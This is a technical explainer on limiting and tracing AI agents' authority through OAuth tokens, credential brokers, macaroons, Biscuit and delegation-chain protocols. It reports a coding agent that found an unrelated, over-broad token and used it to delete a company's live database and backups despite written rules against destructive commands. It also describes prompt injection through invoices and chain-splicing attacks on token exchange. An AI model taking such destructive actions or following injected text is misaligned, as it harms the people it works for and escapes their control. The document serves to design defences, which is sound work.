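The IETF's OAuth group discussed an alternative to DPoP at a meeting on 14 September 2026. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding tokens with an existing standard for signing parts of a web request, instead of DPoP's separate proof. That proof covers a request's address and method but deliberately leaves out its contents to keep DPoP simple. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone altering the contents on the way. A signature over more of the request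 could protect the contents as well. The proposal was still an individual draft in its July revision, and Flanagan points out that discussion by the group does not amount to acceptance.

Neither method helps much when the attacker works through the assistant's own program. Malicious code inside that program can't extract a key from secure hardware, but it can ask the hardware to sign requests for as long as the program is online. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on an office computer and takes them home to avoid the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent the use of proofs prepared far in advance by requiring each one to include an unpredictable value that the server chose recently.

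Prompt injection needs no malicious code. If an invoice leads the model to request the wrong file, the program still signs the request with the correct key, and the proof is valid. The token's scope is then the only remaining limit on what the request can access.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

A credential broker is software that uses a credential, such as a password or token, on an agent's behalf without showing it to the model. The agent sends the broker a request without the credential. The broker checks that the agent may use that service, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never has access to credentials, and a broker is one way to meet that requirement.

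South and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a flight purchase. A user could put credit card details in the agent's instructions and ask it to stay within a budget, but the limit would depend on the model behaving reliably and resisting attacks. They prefer to give the agent permission to buy from a particular booking service, which stores the card and enforces a spending limit.

A broker gives limited protection, because the model can still use a credential it can't see. Suppose a broker enters Maya's password on the file service's login page, and the assistant then continues in the browser. The assistant is now impersonating Maya and can open financials2023 if a link leads there. If the account settings allow it, the assistant could also create a new API key, which the page might display as ordinary text. That key would keep working after the browser session ended, and the broker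 would have no control over it.

A broker is more useful if it also inspects requests. If the assistant works through a programming interface, the broker can allow a request to read a file and block a request to delete one. This is harder in a browser, where the same click may open a document or confirm a deletion, depending on the page. In either case, it helps to give the broker a narrow token instead of Maya's password, so that a mistake in its checks exposes only three folders, not her whole account.

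### A valid token that allowed too much

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. That request also deleted the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

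In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know that it could delete anything else. Written rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but they had no effect on what Railway's servers would accept.

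Railway confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the request was properly authenticated and that the token had the widest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that the token was long-lived. For the job of managing domains, the token allowed too many actions, covered too many resources and lasted too long.

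Crane and Railway disagree about how avoidable this was. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already had tokens for a single workspace or project, and OAuth for outside applications, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right. A token for the test environment alone would have protected the live database. But the workspace and project tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where they work, not which actions they permit, so a project token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data.

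Key binding might not have helped, since the agent was running on the developer's own machine and could perhaps have used a key stored there too. Keeping the token off the disk would have helped. Railway now recommends a connection for AI tools that doesn't store a token in a file. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share. Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The fixed set rules out unlisted actions, but an agent can still misuse a listed one.

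Railway also reduced the harm that an over-broad token can do. Its website already held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. A delay usefully supplements scope limits because it works even when nobody has chosen the right token, though it doesn't protect data that an agent has already sent outside the company.

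These two incidents show the damage an excessive or stolen permission can do, but not how many agents hold permissions they never use. A company could measure this for its own agents by listing what each token permits and comparing the list with several months of logs. If Crane's description is correct, this comparison would have shown that the PocketOS token was used for a few domain changes and that the vast majority of its permissions went unused. Some permissions that go unused for months may still be essential, for example for preparing the annual accounts. A simple count of unused permissions would also give the right to read one log file the same weight as the right to delete a database.

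## Passing authority from agent to agent

When Maya's assistant asks the invoice agent to check supplier invoices against orders, it has to pass on some of its own authority. If it hands over its whole token, the invoice agent can also rewrite the project plans. The grants from Maya to the assistant, and from each agent to the next, form a delegation chain. Most designs follow a rule called attenuation, under which an agent may pass on no more authority than it received.

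### The subset rule

Let A₀ be the set of requests that the assistant may make for Maya, A₁ the set that the invoice agent may make, and so on down the chain. Under attenuation, each set lies inside the one before it:

```
A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ
```

An agent can still write a grant that is wider than its own authority, by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. If G₀ to Gₙ are the grants as written, a request is valid only if all of them permit it. The last agent therefore holds at most their intersection:

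```
Aₙ ⊆ G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ
```

For budgets and expiry times, the intersection is simply the lowest budget and the earliest time in the chain.

Suppose Maya also lets the assistant spend up to $500 on outside services before 18:00, and the purchase orders are in a subfolder of the project's correspondence. The invoice agent in turn uses a scanning agent to read invoices that arrived as images.

| Grant | Files | Budget | Expiry |
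|---|---|---|---|
| Maya to the assistant | Plans and correspondence (read, write), invoices (read) | $500 | 18:00 |
| Assistant to the invoice agent | Orders and invoices (read) | $100 | 15:00 |
| Invoice agent to the scanning agent | Scanned invoices (read) | $150 | 14:30 |
| What the scanning agent actually holds | Scanned invoices (read) | $100 | 14:30 |

The invoice agent had a limit of $100, so it couldn't pass on a limit of $150. Some systems reject such a grant, while others accept it and apply the lower limit. None of the three agents can use this chain to open financials2023, because Maya's grant didn't include that folder.

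Later agents may add conditions to a grant but not drop them. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a delegation system for US federal agencies in which every security rule on the first grant also applies to all later ones. A handover to another agency can only add that agency's rules. If Maya's company required a log entry for each file, the scanning agent would have to meet that requirement too.

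### Two grants of $400

The subset rule compares each grant only with its parent, so it doesn't limit total spending. Suppose the assistant, which can spend $500, authorizes the invoice agent to spend $400 and a second agent, which runs credit checks on suppliers, to spend another $400. Each grant is narrower than the assistant's own, so both pass the check, but together the two agents can spend $800.

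An assistant can pass the same expiry time and folder access to several sub-agents without exceeding its own authority. If two agents may both read the invoices until 15:00, neither can read them at 15:01. But spending uses up a budget, just as each email or deletion uses up a limit on their number. For these limits, the grants to all sub-agents plus whatever the assistant uses itself must add up to no more than the assistant's own limit, such as a $500 budget.

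The assistant could split the money, for example $300 and $200. This needs no shared record, but one agent may run out while the other has money left. This approach also depends on the assistant doing the sum correctly. A service that receives only the invoice agent's token can't check how many other grants exist, so an assistant under an attacker's influence could issue ten grants of $400.

Alternatively, a payment service could keep one balance for Maya's original grant and deduct every purchase that traces back to it. It would have to check the balance and deduct the purchase in a single step, or it could approve two simultaneous purchases against the same full $500. If the agents buy from different companies, no seller sees the total, so the spending has to be counted at the account that pays them all, such as a prepaid card with $500 on it.

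Tokens alone can't track total spending. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, sets a budget ceiling for each token and leaves total spending to the surrounding software. The service that checks an AIP token confirms that the stated budget isn't negative, but it doesn't track what the agent has already spent. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a gateway in front of the tools to check a token's remaining budget, which is counted in calls, not dollars. But its rule for handovers compares a child only with its parent, so an assistant's two sub-agents could each stay within the assistant's budget and together exceed it. To prevent this, the gateway would have to charge both sub-agents' calls to the assistant's balance.

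### Narrower tokens from the authorization server

OAuth Token Exchange also works for later handovers. The assistant sends the authorization server its own token and asks for one limited to the orders and invoices. The new token still identifies Maya as the user but names the invoice agent as the current actor, and it can list the assistant as the previous one. Whether the new token can allow more access than the assistant has is largely left to the server's policy under the standard, so a company has to configure the server to refuse wider requests.

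SentinelAgent uses a stricter version of the same arrangement. Only a central service can sign the tokens in the chain. Before each handover, the service checks that the receiving agent is on its register, that the new scope is a subset of the old one, and that the parent token hasn't expired. Patil measured 8.9 milliseconds to issue a token on a single-computer prototype.

### Restrictions that the holder adds

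An agent can also narrow a token without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014), based on work done largely at Google, introduced the best-known way to do this. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, known as caveats. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code, the signature, from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature, but nobody can work out the key from the signature.

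The file service keeps a root key, k, that it never shares. It creates the assistant's macaroon by signing an identifier with k. Each later caveat uses the previous signature as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "grant 5817: assistant for maya, projectAlpha")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "time before 18:00")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "folder is projectAlpha/invoices")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "action is read")
```

The assistant receives the identifier, the first caveat and s1. To delegate, it adds the last two caveats, computes s3, and gives the invoice agent the identifier, all three caveats and s3, but neither s1 nor s2. When the invoice agent makes a request, the file service starts from k and recomputes the whole sequence. If the result equals s3, the caveats are genuine, and the service then checks each one against the request.

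Suppose the invoice agent tries to gain write access to the invoices by deleting "action is read". The shorter list needs the signature s2, but the agent has only s3 and would have to reverse HMAC to get s2 from it. Removing the folder caveat from the middle also fails, because the agent would need s1 to recalculate the signatures that follow. Changing the wording or order of the caveats changes every later signature. The agent can easily add a caveat, because the key for that is s3, which it already has.

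The restriction applies to the invoice agent but not to the assistant, which still has s1. If the assistant leaks s1, or an attacker persuades it to send s1 along with the files, the invoice agent gets the wider token. Anyone holding a copied macaroon can also use it, unless a caveat ties it to a key. Madden's (2024) slides on using macaroons with OAuth list such a key-binding field among the standard token fields that can serve as caveats. In that OAuth setup, the token expires at the earliest time given in the original token or any caveat, as the intersection rule requires.

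Macaroons are less suitable when several organisations have to check the token. Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the root key, which also lets them create new macaroons, so Prakash describes every verifier as "a potential forger". This doesn't matter for Maya's files, where the file service both creates and checks the token, but her company wouldn't want to give its root key to a supplier. Birgisson and colleagues allow arbitrary caveats, and expiry times are a common example, so Prakash overstates the problem in objecting that caveats are too simple to express time or budget limits. The practical difficulty is agreeing on what the text of a caveat means, and Madden notes that macaroons have no formal standard.

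Biscuit, a newer open token format, replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. That block also contains a second public key, and the matching private key is sent with the token. To add a block, the holder signs it with that private key, includes a third public key in it, and passes on only the newest private key. The recipient can add a block but can't remove one, because it lacks the earlier private key. A supplier could check the chain without being able to create a token. Biscuit also has a common rule language, based on the logic language Datalog, so two services with the same software interpret a restriction the same way.

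### When each method is better

| | Token exchange | Holder adds restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server unavailable | No new handovers | Handovers continue |
| Delay at each handover | A request over the network | A local calculation |
| Chance to refuse a handover | Before the new agent gets a token | When the new agent first uses the token |
| Company's knowledge of the chain | Every token issued | Only tokens that agents present |

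Latency is the weakest reason to prefer local restrictions. In a test of AIP with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one agent handed a task to another and the exchange took about 2.75 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. A 100-millisecond trip to an authorization server would have added about 4%. The delay would matter more in a chain of fast, ordinary programs, or if an assistant started hundreds of helpers at once.

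Availability and control are harder to balance. If the login system fails overnight, an assistant that depends on token exchange can't bring in the invoice agent, and Maya finds the job unfinished. An assistant with a macaroon could continue, but it could also recruit an agent that her company has banned. The company can reduce this risk with a caveat that lists acceptable agents, but it has to think of adding one when it issues the token.

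For Maya's files, token exchange seems the better default. Her company already runs an authorization server, there are few handovers, and the company probably wants to know which agents are involved. The case for local restrictions is stronger when an assistant creates many helpers that last only seconds, or works where it can't reach the server.

### AIP's design and measurements

Prakash published AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, in March 2026, with working software in Python and Rust. For a single handover it uses an ordinary signed token. For longer chains it uses Biscuit tokens with three kinds of block:

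- **Authority block.** This gives the identity at the start of the chain, the permitted tools, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers, which is three by default.
- **Delegation block.** The agent passing on work names itself and the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the handover. The service must reject a block with no reason.
- **Completion block.** The last agent can record a fingerprint of its result and what the work cost. This is optional, and by default the agent reports on itself.

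In Prakash's example, a coordinating agent starts with every tool and $5.00. It gives a research agent search, browsing and $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary helper only search and $0.10. The helper doesn't need to be registered because its public key serves as its identity, and its token expires within minutes.

Checking a single-handover token took an average of 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Checking a chained token with five delegation blocks took longer, at 0.745 milliseconds in Rust and 0.447 in Python. Each block added roughly 340 to 380 bytes, so a five-block chain stayed under 2.5 kilobytes, small enough to send with an ordinary web request.

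In the Gemini test, AIP accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. That figure comes from ten runs on one laptop. The percentage is small mostly because language models are slow. SentinelAgent's full check, which takes about 20 milliseconds, would also have been under 1% of the same total.

Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempts in a security test, which repeated each of six attacks 100 times. The attacks were using a tool outside the scope, exceeding the maximum number of handovers, presenting an expired token, signing with the wrong key, leaving the reason blank and altering the token. The software applies fixed rules, so repeating an attack adds little evidence, and the result is closer to six passed tests than to 600.

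An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. The two it missed, the handover limit and the blank reason, involve AIP features that ordinary tokens lack. An agent could hide its purpose and still pass AIP's check for a blank reason by writing "routine work".

Tests by a system's own designer can still show that the code does what the design requires, and Prakash's tests also show that the Rust and Python versions reach the same decisions. They can't show how the system handles attacks that the designer left out. The six attacks tested didn't include two sub-agents jointly overspending or the reuse of a stolen token before it expires. According to Prakash, AIP doesn't count total spending, and the token alone doesn't prevent such reuse.

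### What other systems check at each handover

AgentCap, SentinelAgent and InterSAGE all limit what a later agent can do, but they check different things.

| | Permitted actions | Amount and time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | Subset of the parent's | Budget and expiry no greater | A reason must be present |
| AgentCap | Same action and resource as the parent's | Budget and expiry no greater | The policy lists permitted purposes for the original token |
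| SentinelAgent | Subset of the parent's, with a list of permitted calls | Parent must not have expired | Software compares the subtask with the user's goal |
| InterSAGE | Subset of the parent's | Expiry no later | No check |

AgentCap keeps the action and resource fixed during delegation because its tokens are already very narrow. A policy engine issues each token for one kind of action on one resource, and in some cases the token allows only one call within 30 seconds. The assistant would have separate tokens for reading invoices and changing plans, and would delegate only the first. The company must also have a rule that allows the first agent's type to delegate to the second's, and each handover must reduce the number of further handovers allowed. For every request, the gateway works back from the last agent to the policy engine, checking each signature and limit and whether anything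 has been cancelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median time of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain. In their controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

AgentCap's larger tests evaluate the gateway and provide little evidence about chains. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks with 949 prompt-injection attacks, the share of successful attacks fell from 33.2% to zero against GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% against GPT-4o. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Much of the protection comes from checking where sensitive values originate. If an account number appears only in an invoice, and not in Maya's instructions or another trusted source, the gateway refuses the payment. Attenuation couldn't block this payment, because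 every grant in the chain may allow paying a supplier. The results depend on policies that the researchers wrote for each set of tools and fixed before the tests. Each figure comes from a single run.

SentinelAgent goes furthest in checking purpose. Its software compares the description of each subtask with the user's original request, partly by using a small language model to judge whether the two contradict each other. The standard model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks, and training on 190 examples raised this to 88.3%. The purpose check still missed 20 of 23 carefully reworded requests. Patil gives examples that no reader could classify from the text alone, such as "Cross-reference applicant data with external databases", which could describe fraud detection or unlawful surveillance.

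Two simpler checks, used without the purpose check, stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 harmless cases. One blocks any call that isn't on the token's list, and the other blocks output of an unapproved type. But Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges building the attack categories so that at least one of the system's checks could catch them. An agent that uses a permitted call for a bad purpose and returns a permitted type of output would still pass both checks.

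*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies attenuation before any agent starts work. The developer declares every permission an agent may ever have, the organisation running it selects a subset, and a central registry signs the result. The agent can then create child agents with smaller subsets. This is meant to stop a compromised operator from exceeding the limit the developer signed. Zou and colleagues argue that AIP lacks this protection, because an attacker who takes over the issuer at the start of a chain can create a token with full permissions. InterSAGE has its own single point of failure, the registry's signing key. The paper describes an architecture and reports no measurements.

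InterSAGE also deals with agents that have their own permissions. Suppose the invoice agent belongs to the accounts department and can read the bank ledger. Attenuation limits the permissions it receives from Maya, but not those its department gave it, so the assistant could ask it for ledger entries that Maya isn't allowed to see. In InterSAGE, a session between two agents has only the permissions that both hold, which would exclude the ledger. This rule prevents a confused deputy, but it could also block legitimate requests. For example, Maya might ask whether the company has paid an invoice, and an agent with access to the ledger could answer "yes" without showing her anything else.

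### Cancelling a chain that is already running

Suppose Maya sees the assistant doing something wrong and cancels its token at 14:10. The invoice agent has a separate token that lasts until 15:00. If the file service checks only signatures and expiry times, the invoice agent can keep working for another 50 minutes.

Short token lifetimes are the simplest remedy. Prakash recommends less than an hour and leaves a full cancellation system to a later version of AIP. The protocol lets an agent's identity document point to a list of cancelled keys, but neither version of the software checks it. An hour is long enough for a program to read thousands of files. With five-minute tokens, the assistant would have to renew the invoice agent's permission at least every five minutes, and the invoice agent would lose access within five minutes if the renewals stopped. A brief network failure could also cut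 it off by blocking a renewal.

A service can instead check for cancellation at every request. AgentCap's gateway does this for each link in the chain, without reusing earlier results. The gateway therefore needs up-to-date information about every agent, which removes much of the benefit of tokens that work offline. SentinelAgent varies the check by risk. Deleting a record or sending data outside requires approval each time, reading personal data depends on a check at regular intervals, and reading public data gets only a later audit. If the interval were 30 seconds and an agent read ten records a second, it could read up to 300 records after the cancellation.

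Cancelling the assistant should also cancel the agents below it. SentinelAgent's central service can do this because it issued all their tokens, and InterSAGE's registry records which agent created which. OAuth Token Exchange doesn't guarantee it, because the standard treats an exchange as a one-off event. Whether cancelling the first token affects the second depends on the implementation, so Maya's company would need to check this before relying on it. With macaroons, all the tokens descended from one grant contain the same identifier, so the file service can block them all by blocking "grant 5817". It could also block a single branch by keeping a list of intermediate signatures it no longer accepts, since it recomputes those signatures every time it checks a token.

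AgentCap can cancel permissions automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% after a refused request or a suspicious result. With the default settings, an agent loses permission to write after two such events and all permissions after three. By the published formula, it needs 79 normal results to make up for one bad one. Automatic cancellation is sensible if the agent is under attack, but if someone has misconfigured a rule, three refusals could shut down a harmless invoice agent halfway through its job.

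None of these methods reverses what an agent has already done. The invoice agent may have paid for credit checks, sent a query to a supplier or passed files to the scanning agent, which can keep its copies after its token stops working. It may also have marked 40 of 90 invoices as checked, and someone has to decide whether to trust those checks. Other agents may have relied on the same work. Patil found that in 5 of 50 tests with pairs of chains, one chain changed a shared record in a way that undermined the other. SentinelAgent's solution is to track which chains have read a record and recheck them when it changes, though this could become slow in a busy system. For actions that can't be undone, a delay like Railway's gives Maya time to intervene.

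### Asking the next agent to restate its permissions

The subset rule depends on both agents describing permissions in the same terms. An invoice agent from another company may have no folder called projectAlpha, and its "read" permission may include downloading.

South and colleagues propose that the receiving agent translate the user's limits into structured permissions and send them back for approval. In their example, a project-management agent forwards a user's request for financial data to an accounting agent, with a plain-language description of what the user authorised. The accounting agent replies with a structured version that limits access to reading two columns, total amount and vendor name, in a dataset called transactions2025. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the system logs it. The accounting agent can later supply a receipt of what it did and which data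 it used.

In Maya's case, the invoice agent might reply that it intends to read supplier names, amounts and order numbers from the invoices. Maya could then say whether she counts that as financial information, which her original instruction to the assistant to stay out of financial folders left open. She would also learn that a second agent was involved, which she wouldn't learn from a macaroon or a token exchange.

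The value of the approval depends on who gives it. If the assistant reads and approves the restatement, the decision is made by a language model that a malicious invoice may already have influenced. Maya is harder to mislead in that way, but she may be asleep, and a chain of five agents would send her several requests for approval. The restatement also comes from the agent whose access it limits, and the text alone does not stop that agent from exceeding those limits.

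The proposal works best with attenuation. Once Maya has approved the invoice agent's restatement, the authorization server could issue a token with exactly those limits, or the assistant could add them as caveats. The file service would then enforce the limits she approved, even if the invoice agent ignored them.

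## What a delegation record proves, and who is liable

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to buy one credit report on a new supplier. The assistant passes the job, along with its whole $500 budget for outside services, to the credit agent, which runs credit checks. At 14:20 the credit agent buys a twelve-month subscription from a credit bureau for $480. The purchase is within the budget and comes before Maya's grant expires at 18:00. Her company doesn't want the subscription, and the bureau won't refund it.

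Both sides can turn to the delegation record, meaning the tokens and signed logs from the purchase. A record like this could support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The credit agent had permission to spend $480 | A valid token whose limits cover the purchase, and a check that nobody had cancelled it |
| Authority passed from Maya to the assistant, and then to the credit agent | A record of each handover, signed by the parties involved |
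| The credit agent sent this order | A signature on the order itself, made as it left the agent's system |
| Maya wanted a subscription | Her original request, or her approval of this purchase |

Permission is the easiest of these to prove. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, includes a formal proof of what a valid chain of grants establishes. If every check passes, a designated person other than the agent approved the exact terms of the first grant, no later grant is wider or lasts longer, and the last grant belongs to the agent that sent the message. The proof assumes that the software signing the grants is honest and that nobody has broken the cryptography. In this case, a valid chain would show that someone at Maya's company approved $500 for outside services, but not that anyone there wanted a subscription.

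### What nested "act" claims record

OAuth Token Exchange, or RFC 8693, can record the path from Maya to the credit agent by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "services.buy",
  "act": {
    "sub": "credit-agent-22",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-7f3" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim names the credit agent, which is acting for Maya now, and the inner one names the assistant, which acted before it. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding on access may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". The bureau could refuse the order if it had banned the credit agent, but it must not accept the order just because a trusted assistant appears in the inner claim.

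This rule makes sense because the authorization server may not have checked every name in the history. When it issues the credit agent's token, it has just checked the credit agent's identity, but it may have copied the assistant's name from an older token, possibly one from another company's server. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes earlier actors as preserved context, and including them does not mean that the current issuer has authenticated them. The profile would also require each "act" claim to identify the naming system behind the agent's name, because two companies could each have an "assistant-7f3".

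*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out two further gaps. An "act" claim identifies the agents but not the limits that applied at each handover, so the bureau can't tell whether the assistant passed on a limit of $500 or $50. The authorization server also writes the claim without confirmation from the agent that delegated. If the assistant's provider later denies that the assistant involved the credit agent, the nested claim shows only what the server recorded.

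### A missing check in Token Exchange

In February 2026, a contributor to the OAuth working group's mailing list argued that the recorded path could be false even when every signature is genuine. The attached write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, concerns the two tokens an agent submits for an exchange, the subject token for the user and the actor token for the agent. The server checks that each token is valid, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that both belong to the same job.

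Suppose Maya's colleague Ben uses a payroll agent that has never worked for Maya. A compromised agent in Maya's chain might submit her token together with the payroll agent's credential. If the server checks them separately, it could issue a properly signed token in which the payroll agent acts for Maya, although nobody authorised this. The optional "may_act" claim makes this harder by naming the agents that may act for her, but it doesn't establish that a named agent's credential came from the same job as Maya's token.

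The write-up addresses the objection that earlier actors are only informational. It argues that companies will use the history anyway, in audits and in rules such as a maximum number of handovers. This is convincing, since an investigator who found the assistant's name in a token would be unlikely to ignore it. However, the write-up is a mailing-list report and doesn't confirm a vulnerability in any product. Its three scenarios are hypothetical, and its author used AI tools to research and validate the argument from the text of the standard. The write-up identifies a check that the standard doesn't require but that individual authorization servers may perform under their own policies.

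The write-up cites as a precedent CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud login service. Microsoft's advisory classifies it as an elevation-of-privilege vulnerability that the company had already fixed, with no action needed from customers. The flaw shows that errors in login systems can be serious, but Microsoft's account doesn't connect it to nested "act" claims or show that anyone has spliced a delegation chain.

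One respondent on the list agreed that the standard had a gap but objected to naming every permitted agent in advance, because an assistant often discovers which agents it needs only while working. Naming every candidate could make tokens very large, and a fixed set would prevent the assistant from replacing an agent that had failed.

The reply suggested an extra step. When the assistant finds an agent it needs, it asks the authorization server for a token for that agent. The server applies a rule, such as accepting only highly trusted agents, or sends the user a notification if the risk is high. The server then names that agent as the token's audience, or intended recipient. At the next exchange, the server requires the audience of the subject token to match the agent named in the actor token. A token meant for the credit agent would therefore fail if someone submitted it with the payroll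 agent's actor token.

Matching the names isn't enough. A compromised assistant could ask for a token with the payroll agent as its audience, and the names would match. The server must first decide whether the assistant may delegate to that agent at all, according to a later message in the discussion.

The write-up also proposes that each server sign a short receipt stating which agent delegated to which, when, and with what scope, so an investigator could check every handover separately. But a server that accepted mismatched tokens would also sign a false receipt, so receipts are useful only in addition to the audience check.

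The working group has not settled on a fix. Several drafts from April and June 2026 address parts of the problem, but the group had not adopted any of them as of those versions. They include McGuinness's profile and a companion, *draft mcguinness oauth actor receipts*, which covers signed receipts and lists a compromised issuer among its security topics.

### Who signs each handover

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the most flexible of these drafts. It gives each job an identifier that stays the same through every exchange, and offers six ways to record the chain, which combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" versions, everyone relies on the authorization server to record the chain correctly. In the "verified" versions, each agent also signs a proof of its own step,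 which the token links cryptographically to the steps before it.

The server can disclose the full chain, part of it, or only the current agent. Maya's company might keep the full chain for audits and show the bureau only the credit agent. That protects information about how the company works, but the bureau then can't base a decision on the earlier agents.

Under this draft, an agent joins the chain only when it makes a request to someone else. The bureau, as the final recipient, would not appear in the chain, although it could choose to sign an acknowledgement accepting responsibility for the request. Prasad and colleagues also warn in the April version that a valid token proves only that one path was accepted. If the assistant had asked two credit agents to do the same job, the token from one purchase wouldn't reveal the other.

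Liu and colleagues instead add a list of signed records to the token, one for each handover. Every record names the delegating and receiving agents and the time, and may include the scope, a detailed policy and a summary of the task. The authorization server must sign each record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too, so that neither the server nor the agent can invent a handover alone or plausibly deny one later. If the company uses the optional signature, the record would counter the provider's denial that its assistant took part in the purchase. The server can also pause and ask the user for approval, for example when an agent delegates to a new agent or to another organisation.

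*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) has a similar list, with a rule that the recipient of each grant must make the next one, which could expose some false chains. If Maya's grant to the assistant were followed by a grant from the payroll agent to the credit agent, the chain would fail because the assistant didn't make the second grant. A false chain would still pass if the names matched. Signatures on individual steps are optional, so a service may have to rely on whoever signed the whole token. Nagabhushanaradhya acknowledges that chains can reveal an organisation's structure and the relationships between its users and agents.

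*Human Delegation Provenance (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) puts more emphasis on the person who starts the delegation. Its token identifies that person and contains a plain-language statement of what they authorised. Each later agent adds an entry summarising its action, and the signature on that entry covers everything before it. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the current session identifier can check the chain offline.

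HDP version 0.1 has a significant weakness as evidence about individual agents, because the issuer's key signs every entry. As Dalugoda concedes, the signature shows that the issuer recorded a step, not that the named agent performed it. Tokens can be checked offline, but to add a step, an agent would need to contact the issuer or hold the issuer's key. Anyone who stole that key could create false tokens in anyone's name. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2. The token's contents are signed but not encrypted, so the bureau could read Maya's request and every agent's summary. Removing her identity from the token would invalidate the original signature.

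Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested three designs against a thief who has one organisation's signing key. Suppose an outside firm runs the credit agent. If only the receiving side signs a handover, someone with the firm's key could claim that Maya's company had authorised a job when it hadn't. The two designs that relied on the receiving side's signature accepted this kind of false claim, and the one that required signatures from both organisations rejected it. The design requiring both signatures still fails if both keys are stolen or the two organisations collude.

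The second signature requires the delegating organisation to be online, and a refusal or a timeout stops the handover. In Liu and Yu's test with a local language model, tasks averaged 770.8 milliseconds with no evidence, 826.2 with a simpler one-signature design and 813.1 with two signatures. With 30 tasks in each group, much of the difference is probably ordinary variation in how long the model took. In a separate test without a model, run across three of Amazon's data-centre zones, issuing the evidence took about 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took about 5.0.

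| Design | Who signs the handovers | Who can check them | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, declared | Authorization server | Services that trust the server | All, some or only the current agent |
| Prasad and colleagues, verified | Authorization server and each agent | Later agents, and auditors with the stored proofs | All, some or only the current agent |
| Liu and colleagues | Authorization server, and preferably the delegating agent | Anyone who can find and trust the keys | Agents, times and any stated limits |
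| OIDC-A | Whoever issues the token; step signatures are optional | Services that trust the issuer of each step | Agents, times, scopes and any stated purpose |
| HDP 0.1 | Token issuer | Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier | The person, the request and the agents' summaries |
| Liu and Yu, two signatures | Both organisations | Anyone with a trusted list of organisations' keys | Organisations, path and fingerprints of outputs |

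Inside Maya's company, the authorization server's signature is probably enough. Two signatures are more useful for the purchase from the bureau, because the firms involved may later have opposing interests. Few companies have anything like this today. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests.

### Proof that an agent produced an output

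A signed handover doesn't show which agent sent the order for a subscription. In AIP's optional completion block, the last agent signs its own report. Prakash acknowledges that a dishonest agent can misstate its result or cost and the signature will still be valid.

Liu and Yu move this signature from the agent to the operator's software. After the agent produces an output, the software hashes it, signs the hash together with the operator's name, an expiry time and other details, and releases the output. The language model never has the key. The bureau can later hash the order it received and compare the result with the signed hash. If someone changed "one report" to "annual subscription" on the way, the hashes will differ.

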